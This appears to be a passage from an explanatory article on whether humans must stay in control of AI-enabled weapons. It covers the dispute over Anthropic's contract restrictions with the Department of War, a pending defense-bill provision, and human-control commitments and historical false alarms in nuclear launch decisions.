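The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, makes the best case against Anthropic's position. In its response to Lin's ruling, the institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But it says a company shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should answer to the public.

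AFPI's objection is a good argument against relying on companies to restrict weapons. Nobody elected Anthropic, it could drop its restrictions at any time, and another supplier may never have had any. But the objection depends on accountable officials having set some limit for the company to respect. Since no statute or treaty requires a human to choose targets, "all lawful uses" can include weapons that choose their own targets. Congress could openly decide whether to require a human to choose, which would answer the objection and give every supplier the same rule.

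According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), the July version of next year's defense bill would forbid the government to designate an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This would let a company refuse to supply AI for autonomous weapons without being blacklisted, but it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from buying that AI elsewhere. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the provision could change or disappear.

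### Nuclear launch

Governments come closest to agreeing on the need for human control in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then.

Congress took a similar position in the defense act for fiscal 2025, which declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no penalty for ignoring this policy, and the statement by Biden and Xi isn't a treaty, but no government is publicly asking for the right to let a machine start a nuclear war.

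Nuclear launch is different because a mistake could kill millions of people. Even a very small chance that a person would prevent one is therefore worth a lot. The decision is also so rare that careful review needs hardly any extra staff. And a country with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to respond within seconds the way a ship's gun must.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to act.

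The main argument for automation is that an attack might kill everyone with the authority to respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to transmit launch orders in that situation. By most accounts, it still relied on officers in a bunker to take the final step.

The commitments cover the decision to use the weapons, but AI could also influence that decision by interpreting warnings of an attack. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning is in the loop, but may have no way of knowing it is false. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.
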